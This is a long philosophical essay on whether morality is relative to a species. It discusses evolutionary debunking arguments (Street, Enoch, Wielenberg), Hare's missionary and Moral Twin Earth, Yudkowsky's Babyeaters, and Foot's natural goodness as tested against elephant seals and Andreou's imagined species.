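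The view that morality is real but relative to a species differs from the view that moral obligation is an illusion. If morality is relative to a species in the way that chocolate is dangerous to dogs, a human who sees nothing wrong in cruelty is mistaken, and there is no illusion to explain. But if moral obligation is an illusion, a person who stops believing in it is right, even if everyone else still shares the illusion. Similarly, nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, but the few who don't are not wrong about its size.

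Ruse and Wilson might reply that they mean only that morality *seems* to come from outside the species when it comes from within. That would be consistent, and only that part of our moral thinking would then be an illusion. But they also say that morality can keep its power over people who understand where it comes from. That is a prediction about human psychology, and it doesn't give someone over whom morality has lost its power a reason to obey it.

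Ruse (1999) later took the view, in *Evolutionary Ethics*, that morality has no foundations and is "a collective illusion of human beings", which our genes produced to make us efficient social animals. He denies that this is relativism, because morality works only if humans share it. He compares morality to language, which is useless to a speaker nobody understands. The comparison does not fit very well, since language is not an illusion. An English speaker who uses "cat" for dogs makes a real mistake, although the rule depends entirely on what English speakers do.

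In the 2020 article Ruse considers the other option, that killing brothers may be natural for "ant-people" and so their duty, but unnatural for us and so wrong. He objects that this leaves more relativism than a philosopher like Moore would accept. He is right, but this would hardly trouble Foot, because she and Thompson had already made the standards of practical reason relative to species.

In his other objection, Ruse imagines humans with exactly our nature who, by some quirk of culture, feel obliged to hate their neighbours. They understand that their neighbours feel the same, so they negotiate and get along. Ruse thinks it absurd that these people could live their whole lives without knowing of an objective duty to love their neighbours. An Aristotelian can ask whether they live as well as people who trust and like one another. If they have no friends outside the family and nobody to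 turn to in trouble, they are missing something that humans need, and they could find this out. If they lack nothing, it is not clear that they are wrong.

Wilson seems to have leaned towards the view that morality is real for humans. He wanted science to discover sound moral codes, and he was willing to call incest evil "without embarrassment". Ruse recalls that Wilson failed to see the naturalistic fallacy rather than rejecting it, because calling the natural world valueless made no sense to him. The two claims in their joint article may simply reflect that Wilson and Ruse never agreed about foundations.

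### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the redundancy argument a more careful form in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, which she defines as the view that some things are good or right independently of what anyone values or would value on reflection.

Street begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to protect their own lives, to put their children before strangers and to return help. Creatures who thought they owed more to strangers than to their own children, or who wanted to punish altruists, would leave few descendants. According to Street, our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding their young, rather than finished moral judgements. These tendencies influenced what people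 judged once they could reason. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might think our own survival good only so far as it helped the community, which is roughly what the termite scholar thinks.

A realist must then explain how this influence is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive by luck, but we have no reason to expect it. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can only test some of our values against others, and the same influence has affected them all.

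If there is a relation, the obvious suggestion is that our ancestors survived better because they could grasp moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. The belief that one should return a favour leads people to return favours, which brings them more help in future whether or not the belief is true. She compares the belief to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Her explanation is simpler and also accounts for tendencies that many of us now reject, such as caring less about outsiders. It doesn't threaten all our beliefs, because we cannot explain why believing in predators was useful without mentioning predators.

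Street's dilemma improves on the redundancy argument because she argues that if realism is correct, we are probably wrong about most of what we value, rather than inferring directly that moral truths cannot exist. She finds it incredible that we could be so wrong, so she rejects realism and suggests that what is valuable depends on our evaluative attitudes. In the version she uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have this reason would survive scrutiny in light of all their other values. Evolution could not then have led us far from the truth, because the truth depends on the values that evolution helped to give us.

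Under this solution, if the termite scholar's love of being eaten survived scrutiny by its other values, the scholar would have good reason to offer up its body. It might also have good reason to eat an injured nestmate who, unusually, wanted to live. Street would then be accepting much the same conclusion as Thompson did when he allowed that Callicles might be right about Martians. On the view she uses as an example, reasons can also differ between two members of one species, so she cannot offer the reassurance that Ruse and Wilson did.

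Foot's theory counts as realist by Street's definition, because what humans need does not depend on what they value. But Foot also makes moral truth relative to the species, which lets her answer the charge of coincidence. Human morality concerns what humans need, and selection had some tendency to make humans care about what they need, so a rough match between their values and moral truth is unsurprising. Street expects this kind of answer from philosophers who identify moral facts with natural ones, and replies that it only postpones the problem, since we would still have to know *which* natural facts are the moral ones.

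David Copp, whose theory resembles Foot's in this respect, had an exchange with Street about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, Copp holds that moral truths concern the codes that would enable a society to meet its basic needs, such as stable cooperation and internal harmony. Selection for social life would have pushed our beliefs toward such codes. Street answers that Copp finds this theory plausible because he has an evolved human mind, so he is checking our moral beliefs against a standard that comes from the same source.

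A termite philosopher, however, might well arrive at Copp's theory that a moral code exists to meet a society's needs, even though the termites' code would differ from ours. Street makes a similar argument for her own theory. She imagines an alien investigator who shares none of our values but accepts her account of what value is, and she takes this to show that the account does not depend on human values. Copp could claim the same for his theory. But many humans, including Cobbe, think that what a society needs may still be wrong.

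### A third factor

Other realists deny that moral truth depends on the species, so they need another way to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain how we have access to the truths they believe in. Normally, if two sets of facts are correlated, one causes the other or consists in it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a blog that explains the paper, notes that a realist like Enoch can't use either explanation, because he doesn't think that moral truths cause our beliefs or that our beliefs create moral truths. Enoch therefore looks for a third factor that explains both.

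Enoch's third factor is survival. Selection has pushed our moral beliefs towards those that help us to survive. If survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good, beliefs that recommend what promotes survival will often recommend something good, and so will often be true. No ancestor needed to perceive a moral truth for this to happen.

According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Erik Wielenberg proposes cognitive faculties such as reason as a different third factor. These faculties evolved because they were useful. Many philosophers agree that if there are rights at all, any creature with certain cognitive faculties has them. A creature also needs such faculties to believe that it has rights. So if there are rights, any creature that believes it has them is correct, and not by coincidence.

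Both explanations look less secure when we apply them to the termites. The termite scholar has reason and language, so on Wielenberg's account it has rights if anybody does. Yet these faculties have not led it to believe in individual rights, which it regards as an evil. Something more than reason must therefore lead humans to believe in rights, perhaps the resentment people feel at being used, and Wielenberg's third factor does not connect that feeling with the truth about rights.

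Enoch's explanation also applies to the termites. Eating the injured helps a colony survive, so the termites' belief that they should do it also promotes something good and is on the right track. This need not contradict what we believe about humans, for whom the practice would be disastrous. But the termite scholar says that individuals have no rights, and a human realist says that every reasoning creature has them. These claims cannot both be correct, although believing each one may have helped the species that holds it survive.

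Much also depends on *whose* survival is good. If it is the survival of each individual, then selection has led the termites badly astray, and we are lucky that our own ancestry did not do the same to us. If it is the survival of the colony, the termites may understand morality better than we do. Selection favours the spread of genes, which few people would consider good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a related objection, that a realist who grants that morally blind causes produced our intuitions is hardly entitled to rely on the intuition that survival is good. A termite could start instead from its intuition that it is good to sacrifice oneself for the colony, and explain just as easily why termites are so often right.

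Enoch could answer that every explanation of this kind has to assume something. We can't show that our eyes are reliable, for example, without trusting some of our senses. This is a fair point, but bats and humans navigate by very different senses and still avoid the same walls, which is some evidence that both are detecting something real. The termites are troubling because they would be as intelligent as we are and would *not* agree with us. Mogensen (2014) raises nearly the same worry in *Evolutionary debunking arguments*. He criticises arguments that depend on the absence of moral facts from evolutionary explanations, and argues instead that evolution can undermine our moral beliefs by showing that they reflect "arbitrary contingencies of our phylogeny", or accidents of ancestry.

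Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues by cases instead. He argues that whether a given normative claim is true or false, a realist can accept one side of Street's dilemma, so Darwin adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. That may be correct, but a termite realist could say the same about its own claims, and neither it nor we would learn from the argument whether our claims were true.

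Realists probably do better to challenge Street's first premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests. Selection gave humans general powers of reasoning, which we trained and then used to discover things that were of no use to our ancestors, such as quantum physics. We may have discovered in the same way that human trafficking is wrong, by recognising what it does to its victims. Street assumes that this never happened when she claims that evolution has contaminated all our reflection. On this view the termite scholar could also come to see that a nestmate who is afraid to die has a reason not to be eaten, much as Sidgwick expected of his superior bee. Wilson's fable can't refute this, because Wilson decided for himself what the termites would believe after all their philosophy, but a realist who is confident that they would come to agree with us is doing the same.

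Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025), which includes an answer to Street, discusses two groups who draw their moral distinctions in different places and argue over which distinction is more natural. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) compares them to two communities of scientists who treat different properties as basic. It makes sense for scientists to look for the most natural way of describing the world, but Clarke-Doane argues that moral facts, even if we knew them, would not settle what to do. The termite scholar could concede that human beings had found the more natural distinction between good and bad, and still wonder why it should stop eating the injured.

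## Hare's missionary among cannibals, and aliens who eat their own children

Ruse and Wilson imagined intelligent aliens for whom cannibalism is right. A human who told one of these aliens that cannibalism is wrong might only seem to be disagreeing with it. Two people on the telephone, one in Cairo and one in Bergen, can argue about whether it is raining "here" and both be correct, because each is talking about his own city. Whether the human and the alien are in the same position depends on what their moral words mean.

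### The missionary's word for "good"

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare discussed a similar conversation between humans in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns their most general word of praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle. Plunkett and Sundell, who disown the story's stereotypes, recount in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that the cannibals apply it to people who are "bold and burly and collect more scalps than average". The cannibals understand that the missionary is praising someone and are puzzled only by his choice of people.

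Suppose the meaning of a word like "good" depended on what people apply it to. The English word would then mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the cannibals' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". If a missionary called a man good who had no scalps, he would not be contradicting the cannibals, just as calling a man tall does not contradict calling him bald. Hare finds this incredible, because the two sides plainly disagree. He concludes that both words have the same meaning, which is to commend, and that only the standards differ.

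For Hare, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement about an action commits himself to a command to act in a certain way. The facts on which he bases the judgement are his criteria, not part of its meaning. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* gives the example of someone who commends knives for being sharp, and who has therefore made what Hare calls a decision of principle.

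Geach agreed with Hare that "good" keeps one meaning while its standard varies, but he thought the standard is set by the noun "good" modifies rather than chosen by the speaker. The missionary and the cannibals are all judging human beings, so on Geach's view there is one standard and at least one side has it wrong. In her early work, Foot also denied that people can simply decide what to count as good. If the cannibals gave their highest praise to people who stepped only on grey stones, the missionary would suspect that his dictionary had mistranslated the word until somebody explained what was good about doing that. Praise for collecting scalps needs less explanation, since a people with dangerous neighbours might admire the courage it takes. The missionary presumably admires courage too, so the two sides' standards may have more in common than Hare's story suggests.

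### Moral Twin Earth

Hare's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that "good" names a natural property. In the 1980s the American philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink defended a version of this view designed to avoid Moore's open question. They compared moral words to scientific ones like "water" and "gold", which people used for thousands of years without knowing the chemistry. Boyd proposed that a word refers to whatever property regulates its use. A property does this if it causes people, over time, to say things with the word that are roughly true of that property. People have often called pyrite "gold", for example, but assayers kept correcting them, so the word went on referring to gold. Boyd suggested that the things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship and health, regulate our use of "good". Brink connected moral properties with "the maintenance and flourishing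 of human organisms", which is quite close to Foot's view.

The comparison with water suggests a test. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ. A visitor who argued with them about whether water contains hydrogen would stop once he understood that they were talking about a different liquid and didn't disagree with him.

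In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a *Moral* Twin Earth, whose people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do. Suppose a consequentialist theory, on which an act is right if it has the best results, describes the property that regulates these words on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates them, described by a deontological theory that rules out some acts even when they would have the best results. If a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five, an Earthling who has thought it through would call this right, and a Twin Earthling would call it wrong. If moral words worked like "water", both would be speaking the truth about different properties, and they could stop arguing. Horgan and Timmons think it obvious that they would still disagree about the surgeon.

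A later version, in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), replaces the twins with Martians. Horgan and Timmons call Boyd and Brink's theory "chauvinistic" because it ties the meaning of moral words too tightly to human standards. Humans and Martians who lived and traded together would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

The same problem can arise within our species. Putnam described a colleague, whom Horgan and Timmons identify as Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is wrong, including spending on public schools. Putnam thought this absurd. The two might never agree, even after more reflection, and if a different theory determined what each man's moral words meant, they would not really disagree about welfare. This is awkward for Boyd and Brink, who wanted ethics to be as objective as science.

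The argument relies heavily on the impression that the two sides disagree, and philosophers have explained that impression in other ways. Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by their words, because they may be negotiating how to use a word, often without noticing it. Two people can know all the rules of chess and still dispute whether it is a sport, perhaps because sports get public money. The missionary and the cannibals might be disputing which actions deserve their highest word of praise. That would be a real disagreement with practical consequences, though both sides probably think they are arguing about killing rather than about a word.

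Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, doubts that the story is as easy to imagine as it looks. On Boyd's theory, the twins' moral words differ in reference from ours only if the two populations would still hold different theories after ideal reflection. But ideal reflection may lead to only a few theories, so two populations that now sound equally moral may well end up agreeing. Merli also suggests that moral words could name natural properties while the last "ought" before acting expresses a commitment about what to do. An Earthling and a twin would then disagree about whether the surgeon should operate, even if "right" meant something different to each. This seems the best of the replies, because it explains why they would still disagree about what the surgeon should do after the difference in meaning had been fully explained to them.

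Hare's successors treat moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, but someone who dislikes a football team does not morally disagree with someone who thinks the team morally unimpeachable. *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* argues that Hare's successors must therefore specify which attitude is the moral one, and that this is extremely difficult. Until they do, they cannot easily claim that their theory explains the Moral Twin Earth disagreement better than Boyd's does. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) also argue that disagreement between communities is no special problem for naturalists who hold that moral claims are, by virtue of their meaning, about natural facts.

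### Are Aristotelians exposed?

The objection is aimed at causal theories of how moral words get their reference. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, its main point is that such theories work for names and natural kinds but not for moral terms. Foot relied on Geach's attributive "good" and never used a causal theory of reference.

Freiman (2013), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, argues that this defeats the objection. He holds that human beings are morally good when they meet the criteria for their kind. The implications for Moral Twin Earth seem to depend on whether its people are human. If they are humans with a different moral theory, "good human" has the same standard on both planets, and at least one planet is mistaken about it, just as Thompson's naturalist was mistaken about her first umbrella jelly. If they are another species, a human who describes a good human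 doesn't contradict a twin who describes a good twin, just as a farmer who says that a good pig is fat doesn't contradict a trainer who says that a good greyhound is lean.

*Moral Twin Earth Strikes Back* (2025) makes two objections to this escape. The first is that it requires Aristotelian claims to be true by virtue of what moral words mean, and they aren't. A Kantian who denies that wrongness has anything to do with the human life form may be mistaken, but she isn't misusing the word "wrong". An Aristotelian could reply that she has misunderstood the nature of wrongness, as people once misunderstood the nature of water. But this reply brings back the comparison with water that created the original problem.

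The second objection concerns what it is for a human to function well. If we describe human functioning without moral assumptions, "good human" will apply to the wrong people. A morally neutral biologist might find that raiding the neighbours has helped humans feed their children, and a skilful raider would then count as a good human. If we build moral assumptions in, the twins can build different ones into their own account of human functioning, and people on the two planets will again be talking about different things. Hursthouse faced a version of this choice when she defined the characteristic human way of life as one that people can *rightly* see as good.

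An Aristotelian can probably tolerate the second objection as long as both parties are human. They are talking about the same animal, so they can argue about what it needs, and courage or honesty may turn out to matter for reasons that neither side invented. But attributive "good" implies that humans and aliens usually don't disagree, and it does not explain why they would seem to.

### The Babyeaters

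That conclusion is easier to accept about Martians with an unusual view of surgery than about the aliens in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote it partly to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements mean and whether they can be true.

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of the story, a human crew meets a ship of crystalline, insect-like creatures who send over much of their literature. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but one or so. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. Their parents love them, and regard overcoming that love as the noblest thing a person can do. The crew call the aliens Babyeaters.

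The ship's expert on alien psychology works out how this began. The aliens' ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in a common pen and could not feed them all. Any one parent gained by putting more children in the pen, but the tribe raised more survivors if the adults culled them. So tribes punished parents who hid a child or favoured their own. The emotions that supported this rule later supported honour, friendship and loyalty as well. The aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy".

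Later the aliens acquired the technology to alter themselves so that each parent would have only one child. They refused to use it, because the winnowing had become the central truth of their lives. An Aristotelian who follows Anscombe can argue that the winnowing may once have been necessary for the species' good but no longer is, and that the children it kills belong to the species too. The aliens would reply that they need it to live as their kind lives. It is hard to say who is right without deciding how much of a species' way of life counts as its good.

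The translation is also less certain than the crew suppose. The humans have only refrained from firing on the aliens, but the aliens' first message includes the line "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies". Hare would say the aliens were calling the humans good, and that "to eat children" is the origin of their word, not its current meaning. But the ship's expert thinks they may have meant it literally, because they could not imagine a peaceful species that did not eat its young. In most of their own science fiction, other species eat their children too. In a rarer kind of story, the heroes must exterminate monsters who don't.

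The crew are horrified. One of them wonders whether they could convince the aliens that they are wrong, but another gently answers that he doesn't believe it works that way. The novelist Peter Watts observes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew have surprising difficulty saying why eating babies is wrong.

### A fixed standard

Yudkowsky had explained his view the year before in a series of essays that culminated in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He holds that when humans ask what is right, they are asking about one particular standard. It consists of the many things humans care about, such as life, truth, fun, art and freedom, and whatever caring about these would lead them to value on reflection. Evolution explains why humans have this standard, but the standard does not refer to evolution or to human approval. A person should drag a child off a railway line because the child will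 then live, not because human brains happen to approve of rescuing children.

The standard is fixed in the sense that "right" would still refer to it if people's wishes changed. If a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would not become right. People would have stopped caring about what is right. The Babyeaters never cared about it. Their word refers to a different standard, which requires the winnowing and which they understand very well. So they are not mistaken about rightness in the way a person can be mistaken about the age of the Earth.

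Yudkowsky thus accepts that two species' moral words might refer to different things, which Horgan and Timmons considered absurd. But he still holds that the Babyeaters' practice of eating their children is simply wrong, not right *for them*, because "wrong" refers to the human standard when a human uses it, even about aliens. He can therefore reject the first step in the argument about Darwin's bees, that a species' social nature settles what is right for its members, and say that it settles only what their moral words refer to.

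It is less clear that all humans share one standard. If what each speaker would care about on reflection determines what "right" refers to, Putnam and Nozick may once again be talking about different things. Readers of the essays have disagreed about whether the standard belongs to humanity or to the individual speaker. Yudkowsky's account depends on humans being fairly alike beneath their disagreements, a psychological claim that could turn out to be false.

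An alien philosopher could also adopt the whole theory. It would say that humans are not mistaken about what its word for "good" refers to, but do not pursue it. Yudkowsky can agree and add that the two standards are still not equally right, because the aliens' standard is appalling by the only standard he refers to when he says "right". But the alien can make the corresponding claim about our standard, in its own language and with as much justification.

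Clarke-Doane extends his point about moral facts and action to a visitor to Moral Twin Earth. The visitor might know everything about what is right and what the twins call "right", and still have to decide which to consult. If Yudkowsky answers that the visitor *should* consult what is right, he is using the human "should". That is enough of an answer for someone with ordinary human sympathies, who has no desire to eat children anyway, but a weak one for Foot's cheat.

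The symmetry also worried one reader of the story, who asked in a comment on *The Super Happy People (3/8)* how humans would want a stronger species with different values to treat them, if humans were willing to alter the Babyeaters by force. That concern gives humans a reason for restraint even if their moral views are entirely correct.

### One sentence, three answers

Suppose a human says to a Babyeater, "Eating one's children is wrong", and the Babyeater denies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* distinguishes two ways of understanding such an exchange. The speakers may have beliefs that cannot both be true, or they may have attitudes that clash. Hare, Foot and Yudkowsky would describe it differently:

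| | What the human means | What the alien means | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Nobody is to eat their children | Parents may eat their children | Yes, in attitude |
| Foot | Eating one's children is a defect in a human | It is not a defect in a Babyeater | No, unless the alien is talking about humans |
| Yudkowsky | The human standard forbids it | The alien standard does not forbid it | No, unless the alien is using the human word |

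If the Babyeater had studied human beings and still insisted that *they* would do well to eat their children, Foot could say that it was wrong about humans and point to the evidence. If it had learned English and used "wrong" as English speakers do, Yudkowsky could say that its denial was false. Hare needs neither of these exceptions in the last column, because on his view the human and the alien have disagreed from the start. But he cannot say that the alien is mistaken about any fact, which is what Foot wanted to say about the Nazis.

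All three can agree that the human and the alien want incompatible things to happen to the child. That conflict would remain after a perfect translation, and is probably much of why the exchange seems like a disagreement. So the fact that the human and the alien would keep arguing is weaker evidence for Hare than he supposed, and does not refute Foot.

Foot's answer is also uncomfortable, because it implies that if the winnowing really is part of living well as a Babyeater, the parent does nothing wrong, and a human who calls it a murderer is mistaken. But compassion is a virtue in humans, and a compassionate person would try to save a screaming child from a wolf without thinking the wolf wicked. Likewise, the human could have good reason to stop the parent without having a moral complaint that the parent ought to accept.

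## Elephant seals that crush pups, and species with both just and unjust members

Elephant seals are real, unlike the Babyeaters, a fictional species that an Aristotelian can doubt is possible. Every winter the seals gather on beaches in California and Mexico to give birth and mate, and the bulls, which can weigh two tonnes, fight over groups of females. A charging bull rolls over any pup in his way and sometimes crushes it. The females conceived these pups a year earlier, often by another male, so a pup the bull crushes may not be his own.

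The American philosopher William FitzPatrick discussed the fights in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), which argues that nature does not contain the standards Foot claims to find there. If he is right, her account fails regardless of the objection about thinking bees, because even an ordinary animal's nature does not aim at the animal's living well.

### What the fighting is for

Moosavi explains in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* (2019) that female elephant seals mate only with the dominant male. Bulls that fight therefore leave more offspring than bulls that don't, so the genes that dispose them to fight have spread, even though the fights injure many bulls and kill some. FitzPatrick concludes that the fighting has a biological function other than the bull's welfare.

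He does not think that Darwin banished purposes from biology. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, he accepts that a heart valve can be defective and that behaviour can have a function in the same sense as a valve. But a heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, and something has to explain why only the pumping is its function. Usefulness won't do, since the noise is useful to doctors. FitzPatrick's answer is that pumping helped hearts to evolve and the noise did not. His argument then runs as follows:

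1. To tell a trait's function from its accidental effects, we have to look at what natural selection favoured the trait for.
2. Selection ultimately favours whatever spreads the genes behind a trait, whether or not it helps the animal.
3. So natural functions ultimately serve the spread of genes, not flourishing.
4. Foot needs functions that serve flourishing.
5. So natural functions cannot give her the standards she needs.

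FitzPatrick adds that the situation might have been different if a benevolent designer had made living things to flourish. The argument would therefore be weaker against Aquinas, who believed in such a designer, than against Foot, who does not rely on God.

A defender of Foot might say that having offspring is part of a seal's flourishing, so the fights serve it after all. FitzPatrick's example of ants is harder to answer this way. Queens and sterile workers are in conflict over how many males the colony should raise. Because ants determine sex as honeybees do, workers whose queen mated only once are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers. These workers do best when the colony puts three times as much into new queens as into males, while the queen, who is equally related to both, does best when the colony divides its resources equally. In some species the workers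 kill some of their brothers, which shifts the balance their way. Killing them need not increase the colony's total output of offspring, and the workers have no offspring of their own, so it is hard to say whose flourishing it serves.

### Another kind of function

Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, defends Foot by rejecting FitzPatrick's first step, because Foot uses "function" to mean the part a trait plays in the life of the species now. Lott uses the characteristic life of the species to tell functions from lucky accidents. Suppose the markings on a tiger's face remind a hunter of his mother, so he doesn't shoot. The markings saved this tiger, but they aren't part of how tigers characteristically survive, as running fast is. A naturalist could learn this by watching tigers, without knowing anything about their ancestors.

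Lott also points out that the seals' injuries do not show that fighting is contrary to their flourishing. For Foot, flourishing is not comfort or even safety. Woodcock (2006), in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel*, notes that the peacock's tail, one of her examples of natural goodness, is a serious burden to the bird. Similarly, a bull that dies fighting can have lived as elephant seals do. Crushing pups seems different, because it does not help the bull win a mate. On Foot's account, it is a by-product of the way elephant seals live, just as the noise a heart makes is a by-product of how it works.

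This position is consistent, but it makes natural goodness less appealing as a model for morality. An excellent bull elephant seal injures his rivals and does not stop to avoid crushing pups, and Foot's method does not guarantee that excellent humans will be any gentler.

FitzPatrick and Lott may not contradict each other. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, suggests that one animal can belong to several kinds. An elephant seal is an organism whose traits spread its genes, and it is also a member of a species that survives and reproduces in its own way. Both descriptions can be true, so the dispute is about why anyone should evaluate the seal by one rather than the other.

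### Does biology need the idea of flourishing?

Foot cannot simply say that biologists use "function" differently, because she claims that goodness and defect belong to living things themselves. Thompson had argued that we need the idea of a life form even to describe an organism. Cell division, for instance, is reproduction in a bacterium but growth in a human, and nothing in the dividing cell determines which it is.

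Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* (2018), replies that this may show only how people ordinarily think about living things, and that science often replaces ordinary ways of thinking. Most people expect a moving object to stop unless something keeps pushing it, and Newton showed that this is wrong. Organic chemists began by studying compounds from living things, which many thought contained a vital force. They later found that they could obtain the same compounds from non-living sources, and redefined their subject as the chemistry of carbon. Biologists could similarly start with life forms and end up with a theory that doesn't need them. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for genes, which leaves no obvious place for an oak's flourishing.

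Moosavi's own defence of Foot relies on the organisational account of function from the philosophy of biology. On this account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, circulates blood that feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own, so its beating helps to explain why it still exists. The account fits physiology, where researchers usually want to know what an organ does now. In 1628, William Harvey worked out what the heart does, long before anyone could explain how hearts evolved.

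But some things maintain themselves without having functions. After a panic attack, a person may watch anxiously for the next one and avoid the places where she might have learned that her symptoms are harmless. Her vigilance and avoidance help sustain the disorder, and the disorder sustains them, but nobody would say their function is to maintain it. Moosavi thinks the difference is that the disorder does the person no good. In her view, functions belong only to systems that can do well or badly.

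Doing well involves more than staying alive. People with Laron syndrome, a genetic disorder, do not respond to growth hormone. They are very short and prone to obesity and metabolic problems, but they have a normal life span and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still regard the hormone receptor as faulty. Moosavi infers that the doctors are relying on an idea of what humans should be able to do, including growing and developing normally, and that this is Foot's idea of flourishing.

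FitzPatrick can explain both examples differently. The receptor evolved to bind growth hormone but fails to, and selection never favoured avoidance for prolonging panic. So the examples do not prove that biologists need the idea of flourishing, although Harvey's success suggests that they can identify functions without the idea of selection.

Even if Moosavi is right, the organisational account does not cover the seals, because it concerns what maintains an organism, and fighting wears a bull out. She accepts that survival is only one aspect of flourishing and that biology cannot fully explain the human good. She adds that if human flourishing requires virtue, violence and deceit would not count as functioning well in a human, even if they prolonged his life. Biology may therefore support Foot's claim that living things have a good of their own, but not her claim that the human good includes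 justice.

### Two sound kinds of caterpillar

Some elephant seal bulls, instead of fighting for a group of females, wait near the water and try to mate with females returning to sea. If this is also how elephant seals live, a bull that avoids fights may not be defective, and a species may have more than one sound way of living.

In *Getting On in a Varied World*, Andreou uses this possibility against Foot. She grants that species have natural standards, but objects to the inference from "humans need justice" to "injustice is a defect in a human". Her main evidence comes from *Mother Nature* (1999), in which the American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes a moth that hatches two broods a year. The spring caterpillars eat catkins, the drooping flowers of the oak, and grow to look like them. By summer the catkins have gone, so the next brood eats leaves and grows to look like twigs.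 A caterpillar's diet in its first three days determines which form it takes. Both forms fool predators, and neither is a defective version of the other.

Andreou then imagines a two-legged mammal, the *shuman*. Some shumans grow up just and others unjust, depending on cues early in life, and each type suits the circumstances it grew up in. The species could not survive without this flexibility. Shumans need justice, because the species depends on some of them being just. But an unjust shuman is no more defective than a caterpillar that looks like a twig. So a species can need justice without every member needing to be just, and Foot has not shown that humans differ from shumans in this respect. Andreou compares Foot's mistake to that of Aristotle, who took the male body as the human standard and concluded that women were defective men.

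Hrdy has suggested that the traits of sociopaths might be a sound response to some conditions in infancy. A baby whose only carer neglects him might do better by growing up to rely on nobody. One could object that such an infancy is abnormal and that the resulting traits are damage, like the paleness of a plant grown in a dark cupboard. Andreou replies that neglect may be a normal part of human motherhood in hard conditions. She claims only that Foot has not ruled out the possibility that sociopaths are sound.

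The shuman example raises the social-nature objection without a second species. Foot and Thompson could accept that Martians might be right to do what is wrong for us, because Martians are not human. They cannot give the same answer about two humans.

Aristotelian naturalism can easily handle the moths. Moosavi observes in *Natural Goodness without Natural History* that a naturalist can make separate general statements about different groups within a species, such as "the summer caterpillar looks like a twig". Foot already needs similar statements for worker bees and queens. But allowing them risks letting "the ruthless human exploits trusting neighbours" describe a sound type of human.

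A defender could try to prevent this with a strict definition of a type, but an example from Moosavi makes strictness look unattractive. In 1942 the morphologist E. J. Slijper described a goat born without forelegs. It learned to hop on its hind legs, which grew unusually large, and it developed a curved spine and a thick neck. It moved this way until it died in an accident at age one. Moosavi argues that on Foot's and Thompson's account the goat was defective, because one goat is not a type. Even the curved spine that let it stand upright would count against it. She disagrees with this verdict and would judge the goat by how its own body worked. Whether or not she is right, requiring a type to be common and recurring would exclude the goat but not ruthless people, who appear in every generation.

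### Mothers who neglect some of their young

Andreou's other imaginary mammal, the *chuman*, cares for newborns that seem healthy and neglects or abuses those that seem weak. It does this because it has evolved to respond emotionally to certain cues, not because it calculates. Every sound chuman is both kind and cruel, so the species does not divide into kind members and cruel ones.

Some real animals are much like this. The ornithologist David Lack found that birds that tried to rear every egg they laid did not necessarily raise the most chicks. A mother bird that drives a predator from the nest may do nothing while an older chick attacks the youngest. Golden hamsters eat some of their pups when conditions are poor. Hrdy thinks a mother's commitment probably depends on circumstances in every mammal species. For the same reason, Andreou thinks Foot was rash to say that a lioness is defective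 if she fails to feed her cub or teach it to hunt.

Humans usually have one baby at a time, so they have less to gain from being selective, but Hrdy argues that they sometimes are. When one sex is likely to give a mother many more grandchildren than the other, she can leave more descendants by favouring it. Hrdy regards the killing of infant girls as an extreme case. Her book includes a photograph of a five-month-old girl dying of malnutrition beside her plump twin brother. Andreou calls such favouritism a natural strategy that is often immoral, and concludes that what is naturally sound in humans sometimes conflicts with what is morally good.

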